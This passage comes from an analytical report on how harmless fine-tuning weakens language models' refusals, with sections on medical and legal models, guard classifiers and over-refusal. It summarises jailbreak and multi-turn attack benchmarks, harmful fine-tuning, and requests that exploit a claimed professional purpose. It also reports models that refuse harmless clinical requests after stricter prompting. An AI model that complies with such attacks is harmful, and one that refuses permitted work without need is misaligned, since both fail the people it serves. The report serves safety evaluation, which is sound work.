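The overall score is steadier than the individual verdicts because changes in both directions partly cancel out over hundreds of requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those sample sizes are suitable for finding the most common verdict, but a deployer with many users also needs to detect rare failures. If a model answers a request harmfully one time in ten, it will still refuse three times in a row 73% of the time. The deployer should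 therefore test at the temperature its product uses, and record how often each request gets a harmful answer as well as the majority verdict.

Someone should also read a sample of the answers, especially if the training data had a fixed format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model, since incoherent answers usually score high. They also suggest rewriting the test requests in the product's format. A model that answers only with option letters could pass a test of open questions and still choose a harmful option from a list.

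The random seed matters less to a company that deploys the exact checkpoint it tested, because the test covers any damage from that training run. It matters more if the company retrains, for example every month on new transcripts. Each run can weaken refusals by a different amount, even with the same settings and kind of data, so last month's test result doesn't carry over to the new version.

Random variation is a bigger problem when a company compares two ways of training. The three runs of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca gave 34.4%, 47.2% and 59.0%, a standard deviation of about 12 points. If further runs varied by the same amount and followed a normal distribution, two identical training runs would differ by at least 20 points about a quarter of the time. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and most combinations of model and dataset varied less. But a company that trained once with a protective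 method and once without it could easily mistake the effect of a lucky random seed for protection. To tell the two apart, it would need to train several times each way and compare the averages.

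## Why harmless training data weakens refusals

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After Cao and colleagues trained it on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it answered with a numbered plan. When the original model was instead given the same amount of training on maths problems, it still refused. Neither dataset teaches a model to help with robberies. Some explanations for the difference concern the model's weights and others the training data, but none accounts for all the results.

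### How little a refusal depends on

Refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful requests from Qi's 2023 fine-tuning experiment. The model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The team then made the version of the model without safety training start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that opens this way rarely goes on to provide what was requested.

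Safety training seems to take this shortcut. In a comparison of models with and without safety training, the predicted words differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond those tokens. People who write example answers rarely start a harmful one and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

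Fine-tuning on harmful data also changes those opening tokens most. Six weight updates on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. This shows that a small change can remove refusals, but it doesn't show that benign data makes the same change.

Refusals also depend on a small part of the model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes this part as a direction, calculated by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The paper found that weakening the activity along this direction makes a model refuse less, while strengthening it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

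Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later complicated this account in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including harmful requests, incomplete ones and ones beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The directions seem to share a component that affects whether the model refuses, while their differences mostly affect how it words the refusal.

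These findings explain why refusals are fragile, but not why training on an unrelated task would disturb the few things that refusals depend on.

### The geometric account

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats every change to a model's weights as a direction in a space with one dimension per weight. If refusals were sensitive to 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random change would on average have only one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so unrelated training should almost never affect refusals.

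The paper's explanation is that training follows a curved path. Each step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the fine-tuning loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. Because the loss is curved, that direction changes as the weights move. Training can therefore start at right angles to the sensitive directions and later move the weights along them.

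The argument uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ*, θ(t) | The weights before fine-tuning, and after training for time t (roughly the number of steps times the step size) |
| Δu | The damage: the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal answers, which here are refusals |
| F | The Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's answers to harmful requests change when the weights move in each direction |
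| P | An operation that keeps only the part of a weight change in the most sensitive directions |
| λ | A lower limit on how sensitive each of those directions is |
| g | The gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*; training first moves the weights along −g |
| ∇g | How the gradient changes as the weights move, which is the curvature of the loss |
| γ | A lower limit on how strongly the curvature pushes the weights into the sensitive directions |
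| ε | A small upper limit on the first step's push into those directions, and on the total sensitivity of all other directions |
| t₀ | The end of the period that the bound covers |

The theory requires three conditions. Nearly all the sensitivity must lie in a few directions, each with sensitivity of at least λ. The first step must have almost no component in those directions (‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars mean length). The curvature must then move the weights along those directions (‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ).

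For a short time t, the weights move by

θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·∇g g + smaller terms.

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, but the second contributes at least (γ/2)t², measured in units that account for sensitivity. The theory assumes that the original model already refuses as well as it can, so damage grows with the square of this drift. Half the square of (γ/2)t² is γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues state the result as

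Δu ≥ C·λ·γ²·t⁴ for t up to t₀,

where C is an unspecified positive constant. Their formal definition of γ already includes sensitivity, so the extra λ affects the size of the bound but not how it grows over time.

Doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16, because (2t)⁴ = 16t⁴. If the bound guaranteed damage of at least 0.001 after 10 steps, it would guarantee at least 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40, as long as t₀ had not passed. The actual damage could exceed this minimum and need not grow 16-fold. Damage here is a change in log-probability, so 16 times the damage doesn't mean 16 times as many harmful answers.

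The bound stops applying at t₀ because its approximations hold only near the original weights. The proof shows that t₀ exists but doesn't give its value, so a deployer can't convert the bound into a safe number of training steps. The bound is also weak at the start of training. The full result subtracts εt from the drift, which leaves no guarantee until t exceeds about 2ε/γ. Another error term grows with the cube of the weight change, so at very small t it exceeds the main term, which grows with the fourth power of t. The formula is therefore informative only where both errors are small compared with the main term.

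### Testing the geometry

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they didn't measure the fourth-power growth, and calculating the effect of curvature required too much computation. Instead, they scored how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones. With low-rank adapters, it showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. The score requires the weight change from a finished training run, so a company can't use it to choose data without training first.

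In the paper's own results, benign fine-tuning didn't always cause the damage, although the paper calls it inevitable under its three conditions. After adapter training on maths problems or on chat summaries, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. It measured how far the weights moved in a "danger" direction, found by training the same starting model on harmful data. Early in training, the weights moved quickly in this direction, but a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. The late collapse fits the idea that damage accelerates as the weights move further from their starting point. The fast early movement is harder to reconcile with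 the idea that the weights at first avoid the sensitive directions, although the danger direction isn't the same as the directions in Springer's theory.

The timing in Cao and colleagues' experiments also suggests that the fourth-power rule covers very little of a normal training run. If it described all 200 steps, only (25/200)⁴, or 1/4,096, of the final damage would have occurred by step 25. But by then, in the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the share of harmful requests answered had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the two measures of damage differ and t₀ could come before step 25. But it means the theory explains little about the period when companies would see most of the damage.

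### Conflicting examples or general drift

According to an older explanation, a few harmless training examples may weaken refusals by shifting the model's weights against safety training, or in much the same direction as harmful examples would. Researchers call this gradient conflict. If it were the main cause, a company could protect refusals by leaving those examples out.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, using two ranking methods from earlier research. The team trained all the weights of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, two of which had received extra safety training. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

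| Starting model | Before | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra training on 256 safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra training on about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

In the second row, choosing the least conflicting examples avoided about a third of the damage, so conflict matters. But every selection still left the attack success rate above 50%, and one did worse than random examples. The examples were ranked only against others in Alpaca, so even the least conflicting ones may conflict with safety to some extent. The result is still good evidence that filtering out the worst examples isn't enough.

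The paper attributes the remaining damage to general drift in the last layers of the model, which turn its internal signals into words. After fine-tuning, refusals were 11.2 times as sensitive to one set of weights in the final layer as before, while answers to science questions were 1.2 times as sensitive. Signals favouring a refusal still grew as the model processed a harmful request, but signals favouring compliance grew more.

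To test whether the late layers caused the change, the team copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the late layers caused the change, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word. Copying them would restore the refusal even if the damage had occurred much earlier in the model.

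Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples also lowered the MMLU score, a broad measure of knowledge, from 66% to 52% for the version with 256 extra safety examples. When that version was trained with low-rank adapters instead, its MMLU score did not fall, and its attack success rate rose to 24.5%, compared with 85.7% under full fine-tuning. A company that checked its model's general abilities would probably have rejected the fully fine-tuned version, so the 83% in the table is a poor estimate of how much ordinary customisation weakens refusals.

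### Similarity to the original safety data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked at the data originally used to teach the model to refuse. They suspected that fine-tuning would weaken refusals more if this safety data resembled the fine-tuning data, because both would then rely on the same weights.

Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the team built its own chat models from Llama-2. For each fine-tuning task, it chose the safety examples whose activations were most similar to those for the task data, the least similar examples, or a random set. It then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

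In all eight benign comparisons, the models with the most similar safety data ended up 3 to 10 percentage points more harmful than those with the least similar data. The gap was largest for Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on SAMSum, which gave unsafe answers to 80.3% of test requests when its safety data was similar and 70.0% when it was dissimilar. Part of that gap probably existed before fine-tuning, since the 13B models with similar safety data started out 6.3 points more harmful on average across the tasks.

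The evidence for a general rule is also mixed. If similarity were the main cause, random safety data should fall between the other two, but in three of the eight comparisons it did worse than the most similar data. The amount of safety data seemed to matter more. Using all 7,774 safety examples lowered the 70.0% figure to 53.3%, even though the full set included the examples most similar to SAMSum. Similarity is a plausible risk factor, but most of the gaps are no larger than the differences Cao and colleagues found between random seeds.

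### Harmless requests that the model used to refuse

Some harmless data directly trains a model to stop refusing. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and a company may fine-tune a model to correct this. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this fine-tuning also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

Four training sets paired the same 100 harmless answers with differently worded requests. Llama-3.1-8B became more harmful when trained on requests it had originally refused more often. Before training, it refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on the original wordings gave a score of 1.00, almost the same as before fine-tuning. Since the answers were the same, the differences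 must come from the requests.

The team ran each set only once, but the steady increase is hard to explain by chance alone. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning weakened refusals of harmful requests much less when the model could learn a narrow exception for some obvious feature of the training requests.

A security firm that trains a model to answer questions it used to refuse could therefore weaken refusals more than a retailer that trains it on delivery questions. A content filter wouldn't detect this risk, since every training example is harmless. The firm could check for it by sending its training requests to the model before fine-tuning and counting the refusals.

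This explanation doesn't account for most of the damage from ordinary instruction data. In the 2023 experiment, refusals weakened even though the researchers had removed examples that touched on safety. *Safety Offset Learning* found little damage from a cleaned version of Alpaca, but Cao and colleagues found that the same Llama model answered 34–59% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca or either of two other instruction datasets. The studies used different training settings, test requests and measures of harm, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from cleaning the data.

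### Did the model simply forget?

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, because the same weights serve both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) attribute weakened refusals to it, with refusal as the old skill and the customer's task as the new one. They tested three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that methods designed to prevent forgetting led to lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence for forgetting, because some of these methods keep showing the model examples of refusals, which would probably help whatever the cause.

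Fine-tuning may make a model forget how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, its activations should stop distinguishing them. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which compute a score from a model's activations. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. One probe used the activations at the end of the user's request, and another used those just before the answer began. They measured separation as the difference between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

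At the end of the request, all 138 fine-tuned versions had 97–113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, versions with weakened refusals had a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

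This is strong evidence that the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It also fits the earlier finding that refusals depend on how an answer begins. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes may have partly picked up on differences in style. On requests from other collections, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The separation at the end of the request was still better preserved, but it was no longer fully intact.

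The probes can't rule out a broader kind of forgetting. Models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training, so a model that had lost everything safety training taught it could still pass the test at the end of the request. It might have lost only the tendency to refuse requests it identifies as harmful. This kind of forgetting is hard to distinguish from the explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, that harmful requests no longer reliably lead to refusals.

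The speed of recovery is another clue. In that study, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. A model that had lost the distinction would probably need more than ten examples to relearn it. The team also made one fine-tuned model begin its answers with an apology, which lowered its attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing any weights. They interpret this as a sign that the model's knowledge of safety survived. But Qi and colleagues, in their 2024 study, got an even larger drop from a model that had never had safety training, so the test mainly shows how much an opening phrase affects the rest of an answer.

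Refusals and general knowledge also declined at different rates. After 100 Alpaca examples, the same Llama model had lost most of its refusals, while its MMLU score had fallen from 66% to 52%. After 5,000 examples, its MMLU score was 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its attack success rate had fallen slightly to 74.8%. Ordinary forgetting may therefore explain much of what heavy training does to a model, but it doesn't explain why the model lost most of its refusals so early.

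### Whether the findings apply to the largest models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.7 to 13 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, including three sizes from one family. The table covers 15 adapter runs for each size and uses the same ten-point threshold for weakened refusals.

| Model | Runs with weakened refusals | Harmful requests answered in those runs | Separation kept just before the answer |
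|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 23.3–33.7% | 44–53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 13.2–35.8% | 35–49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 13.2–21.9% | 57–76% |

The largest model lost fewer refusals than the smallest, but the 14B results don't show a steady improvement with size. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost its refusals after harmful fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model, which, like many of the largest models, uses only some of its weights for each token. That model had 30 billion parameters in total, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

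Theory doesn't settle the question either, because the geometric account doesn't predict how sensitivity or curvature changes with model size. If the number of sensitive directions stayed the same as models grew, a random weight change would be less likely to affect them, but training doesn't change weights at random.

For the largest hosted models, outsiders can measure refusals but can't inspect the weights or activations. The 2023 experiment showed that benign fine-tuning could weaken refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not whether the cause was the same as in small open models. Providers could test this. Cao and colleagues' probes need only one pass through the model per request, with no generated answer or AI judge. For each original model they tested, the probe readings ranked its fine-tuned versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened.

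## Medical and legal models after fine-tuning

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the training data to study refusals. Hospitals and law firms are more likely to use a model that a developer has adapted for their profession, often from an open-weight model with published safety results. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, published in April 2026, tested whether such results still hold for the adapted versions. It covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, controlled fine-tunes of open models, and the originals. The controlled fine-tunes make it easier to attribute a change in safety to the fine-tuning.

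Cisco's earlier *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* reported that versions of the older Llama-2-7B adapted for fields such as biomedicine were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks. *Safety Drift*, which used both general and profession-specific safety tests, found much less uniform results. Benign fine-tuning caused large changes, but models, including medical ones, frequently became safer on some tests and less safe on others.

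Some disagreement between tests would arise by chance. If fine-tuning had no effect and scores on five independent tests each rose or fell at random, all five would move in the same direction only about 6% of the time. Scores also vary between training runs, but chance is still a poor explanation for large changes. The tests more likely disagree because they measure different things. For example, a model can keep refusing to explain how to build a bomb while becoming more willing to help a doctor falsify a record.

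Averaging tests can hide a large fall on one of them. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) average seven tests into one refusal score, so a fall of 35 percentage points on one test lowers the score by only five. They cite the *Safety Drift* results as evidence that no single test reliably summarizes a model's safety.

*Safety Drift* criticises the common practice of testing only the original model and assuming that the fine-tuned version is equally safe. Its results support that criticism, since neither a good nor a poor result for the original shows how safe the medical version is. The study recommends testing again after fine-tuning, in conditions close to the model's actual use.

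### Two medical models and their originals

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with Japanese conversations designed to make them violate medical ethics. The conversations are based on 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, such as those on informed consent and end-of-life care. AI models wrote harmful questions that violated each guideline and built them into conversations using seven kinds of jailbreak. Medical professionals reviewed all 2,345 conversations in the final test, each of which has three turns.

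Two AI judges score every answer from 1 to 10, where 10 is the safest, and the team averages their scores. A score of 1 or 2 means the model completely failed to refuse and gave dangerous or unethical content. The test included two medical models that their developer had fine-tuned from Qwen3 models, so the team could compare each with its original.

| Original model | Score | Medical version | Score | Change |
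|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.60 | II-Medical-8B | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.40 | II-Medical-32B-Preview | 4.85 | −1.55 |

A one-point fall in these scores, which are not percentages, can happen in different ways. If every answer scored either 10 or 1, complete failures would have risen from 49% to 61% for the smaller model and from 40% to 57% for the larger one. Real answers also score in between, so the same drop could come from many answers each being slightly worse.

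Neither original model scored high, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 in every turn. The 32-billion-parameter medical model also scored lower than the original 8-billion-parameter model, so a hospital that chose the larger model could get weaker refusals.

Fine-tuning damaged the larger model more, but two pairs of models from one developer aren't enough to show that size makes the damage worse. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 and found a slight tendency for larger models to be damaged less. The evidence that fine-tuning made the medical models less safe is more convincing, because the two judges agreed almost perfectly on the models' average scores (a correlation of 0.975), though only moderately on individual answers (0.64). The medical models were also vulnerable in English, so the weakness wasn't specific to Japanese.

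Across all the models, the median score fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the third. Liu and colleagues conclude that conversation gradually weakens a model's defences. That may be partly true, but the conversations typically open with a harmless question and become harmful later, so some of the fall would have occurred even if the defences had stayed the same.

### Dangerous medical questions

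*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses single questions, whereas every conversation in *JMedEthicBench* is a multi-step attack. Its test, MedHarm, has 1,100 high-risk medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a pregnancy. AI models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds removed or rewrote the implausible ones. Some queries ask for harmful information directly, others use a fictional setting, and about 40% claim a professional or forensic purpose.

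An AI judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 family scored the answers. It counted an answer as unsafe if the answer contained any unsafe medical content, even partial or hedged. It separately counted answers with concrete instructions that someone could follow to cause harm. It also scored safe helpfulness, giving credit to answers that left out the harmful details but still offered useful guidance, such as when to see a doctor.

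| Model | Unsafe answers | Usable harmful instructions | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B (medical) | 23.9% | 19.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 20.7% | 18.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B (medical) | 22.6% | 19.1% | 80.0% |

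All four medical models gave more unsafe answers than the general model from the same family, but the increase ranged from about 2 to 60 percentage points. The two-point difference for Qwen is small enough to be due to chance. Three medical models related to the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to 5%, 24% and 61% of the queries, so how a developer builds a medical model seems to matter more than its medical focus. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that training on medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact.

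Li and colleagues also tested FuseChat versions of the same two general models. These versions are fine-tuned, but not for medicine. The Llama version gave unsafe answers to 4.5% of queries, and the Qwen version to 26.9%.

The UltraMedical gap may overstate how many refusals fine-tuning removed. Developers can build a medical model from a raw model that has had no refusal training, instead of from the chat version. If that happened here, the gap partly reflects refusal training that the developer never added. The risk to a hospital is the same, but the remedy is different because there would be no earlier behaviour to restore.

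General models also gave unsafe answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no medical fine-tuning, did so for 38.9% of the queries. Among the models tested through a provider's service, the rate was 0.2% for GPT-5.3, 4.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.7% for Grok 4.3.

Averages like these can hide a serious weakness in one category. Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the queries that presented chemical or biological weapons as a medical matter. Since each category makes up a tenth of the test, this one accounts for about 7.6 points of Grok's 8.7% overall rate of unsafe answers, and the other nine categories had almost none. A hospital that looked only at the total would miss how severe the problem was in that category.

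MedHarm mostly tests resistance to misuse. More than 80% of its queries are rated high or critical risk, and hospital staff would rarely ask questions such as how to poison someone undetected. The 61% rate therefore means that UltraMedical would often give an unsafe answer if a patient, visitor or employee asked for something dangerous. It is not an estimate of how often the model would give unsafe answers to a hospital's everyday questions.

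### Evidence that medical training can help

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested models that control a robot in a simulated patient room. The model receives an instruction and either refuses or replies with commands for the robot, such as moving to a bed or picking up an object. With help from AI models, the team wrote 270 harmful instructions, including orders to ignore an emergency alarm and to show a patient's records on a television. An AI judge decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

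Across 72 models, the average violation rate was 54.4%. Seven of 14 medical models were safer than their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rates were 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.451).

This is good evidence against the claim that medical fine-tuning always weakens refusals, but 14 pairs are too few to show that it has no overall tendency. If medical training made 70% of models less safe, about 9% of samples of 14 would still include at least seven models that hadn't become less safe. Some of the models come from the same developers, so they provide less information than 14 independent ones would.

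Results were more consistent for particular developers. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher violation rates than their counterparts, while the UltraMedical models had lower ones. Google's MedGemma was less safe than the original at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

UltraMedical was thus safer than its counterpart when controlling a robot but far less safe when answering MedHarm's questions. Different baselines partly explain this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of MedHarm's questions, so a medical version had little room to improve. In the robot study, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%, so there was much more room.

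The output format may also affect the robot results. A model that had become worse at writing robot commands could carry out fewer harmful instructions without being more likely to refuse them. The researchers also tested harmless instructions, but they counted explicit refusals, so that test might not reveal failed commands. A hospital considering UltraMedical for a chatbot should give more weight to MedHarm, which tests written answers, than to the robot results.

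### Separate guard models

Li and colleagues also tested four guard models, safety classifiers that a deployer can place in front of any model. They used the 1,100 MedHarm queries and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam.

| Guard model | Dangerous queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 96.6% | 3.8% |
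| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI-omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% |

The figures for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma are based on the paper's counts of blocked queries, which don't match the higher percentages printed beside them (97.5% and 98.5%).

A guard is most useful in front of a model with weak refusals. Llama Guard let through only 1.4% of the dangerous queries, so behind it UltraMedical could have given unsafe answers to at most 1.4% of them, compared with 61.2% on its own. That limit applies only to queries like MedHarm's, and someone who kept rewording a blocked request might get more through.

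When dangerous questions are rare, a filter can block many more harmless questions than dangerous ones. If a hospital assistant received 10,000 questions, ten of them dangerous, Llama Guard would stop nearly all ten but also block about 740 harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation model would block about 20 harmless questions and miss five or six of the dangerous ones. The wrongly blocked questions tend to come from the same departments. Li and colleagues' examples concern palliative care, sedation in intensive care, and toxicology, where staff routinely discuss drugs that can stop a patient's breathing.

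Blocking also removes useful advice. With Llama Guard in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell from 96.2% to 1.3%. The model had usually declined the dangerous part and offered something safe instead, while the guard stopped it from replying at all. A bare refusal could endanger someone asking about an overdose. A deployer could recover some of the loss by replacing the standard block message with one that fits the subject, such as the number of a poison centre or a crisis line. But for a model that already refuses this well, Llama Guard adds little protection and removes a lot of useful advice.

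### Refusal and clinical quality

Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests. Hospitals are more often concerned with whether the model answers honest questions correctly and completely, which these tests don't measure. People often call both "safety", but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to only 4.1% of MedHarm's queries. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, describe a study called NOHARM, in which researchers compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with the judgments of 29 physicians. GPT-5.5 did best, but 8.9% of its answers could still have caused severe harm, compared with 24.5% for the worst model, Llama 4 Maverick. Making a model refuse more malicious requests wouldn't correct these errors, because none of the cases involved a harmful request.

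*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a test of twenty models' clinical decisions, led by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time, and 10.1% when the prompt included a brief safety reminder. The study used prepared instructions, so it doesn't show how many patients such choices would harm in practice.

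Fine-tuning can affect clinical quality separately from refusals. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 clinical cases, first in tidy form and then with the complications of real consultations. The models performed similarly on the tidy cases. In 40 cases, the added complication was a patient who contradicted the medical evidence, for example by denying any drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol damage. In these cases, the original Qwen3-8B abandoned 27.3% of its correct judgments, and a medically fine-tuned version abandoned 50%.

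Those percentages come from few cases. The fine-tuned model changed its answer in 14 of the 28 cases it first got right, and the original in 9 of about 33. If the two models were equally likely to change a correct answer, a gap this large would still appear roughly one time in ten. The finding is a good reason to test medical models on contradictory cases, but it doesn't establish that medical training makes models easier to sway.

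Exam scores are also a poor way to check whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model for medicine, its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam barely changed.

Clinicians can help with both kinds of test, because an AI judge may miss a dangerous answer. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) tests how safely fine-tuned models answer patients, and its AI judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample of answers.

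### What a hospital may want refused

Some refusals get in the way of medical work. An emergency doctor may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, and a palliative care nurse may ask which combinations of sedatives are safe at the end of life. Caution with both questions is reasonable in a model trained for the general public. A hospital would probably want both answered, but would still want the model to firmly refuse requests to help poison someone covertly, falsify a record or reveal another patient's details.

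Lawyers have similar needs. A defence lawyer has to discuss how a fraud worked, and an employment lawyer has to discuss race, sex and disability in detail. *DART* (2026) trained a Llama 3 model to recognise when an answer should differ between groups of people and when it should not. On 280 realistic questions about medicine, law, policy and education, refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%, and the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%. Most of the refusals that disappeared were probably mistakes, but a general test that counted every refusal as safe would have shown a loss of safety.

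There is much less public evidence about legal models than about medical ones. *Safety Drift* includes legal models, but *JMedEthicBench*, MedHarm and the robot study cover only medicine. A law firm can conclude from these studies that it needs to test its own model, but not whether fine-tuning is likely to have made that model refuse more or less often.

Removing only a model's unwanted refusals is difficult. *Safety Offset Learning* found that training a model on harmless requests it used to refuse also weakened its refusals of harmful ones. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to answer more toxicology questions is doing the same kind of training.

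Stricter instructions can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto changed the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates to include a general reminder to behave responsibly. Their average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The smaller MedGemma model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make it useless as an attendant.

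The researchers' test of harmless instructions is a useful template for hospitals. They rewrote each of the 270 harmful instructions as a similar harmless one, so that a model had to respond to the meaning and not to alarming words. Across all 72 models, those with lower violation rates didn't refuse harmless instructions more often. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions with the fewest violations tended to refuse harmless instructions most often. Each family had only seven models, but the pattern suggests that choosing a better model can improve both measures, while choosing a more cautious version from the same provider may not.

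A hospital could write such pairs for each sensitive subject and record both error rates before and after fine-tuning, because a single refusal rate can't show whether the model meets the hospital's target for each subject. If only verified staff can use the system, the hospital might accept more harmful answers about toxicology in exchange for refusing fewer doctors' legitimate questions. It might accept almost no harmful answers about patient records.

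Some requests can't be judged safe or harmful from their wording alone. One of the harmful instructions in the robot study is to increase the oxygen on a patient's life-support machine, which would be an ordinary order from the doctor in charge but a dangerous one from a visitor. A model that accepts whatever users claim about themselves would follow the order from a visitor posing as the doctor, and many of MedHarm's queries include a claimed professional purpose to exploit this weakness. The hospital can check who has logged in, but the model can't. The hospital can therefore give toxicology answers to pharmacists and withhold them from users of its public chatbot. It can also require a clinician's approval before any device changes its settings.

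## Methods for keeping or restoring refusals

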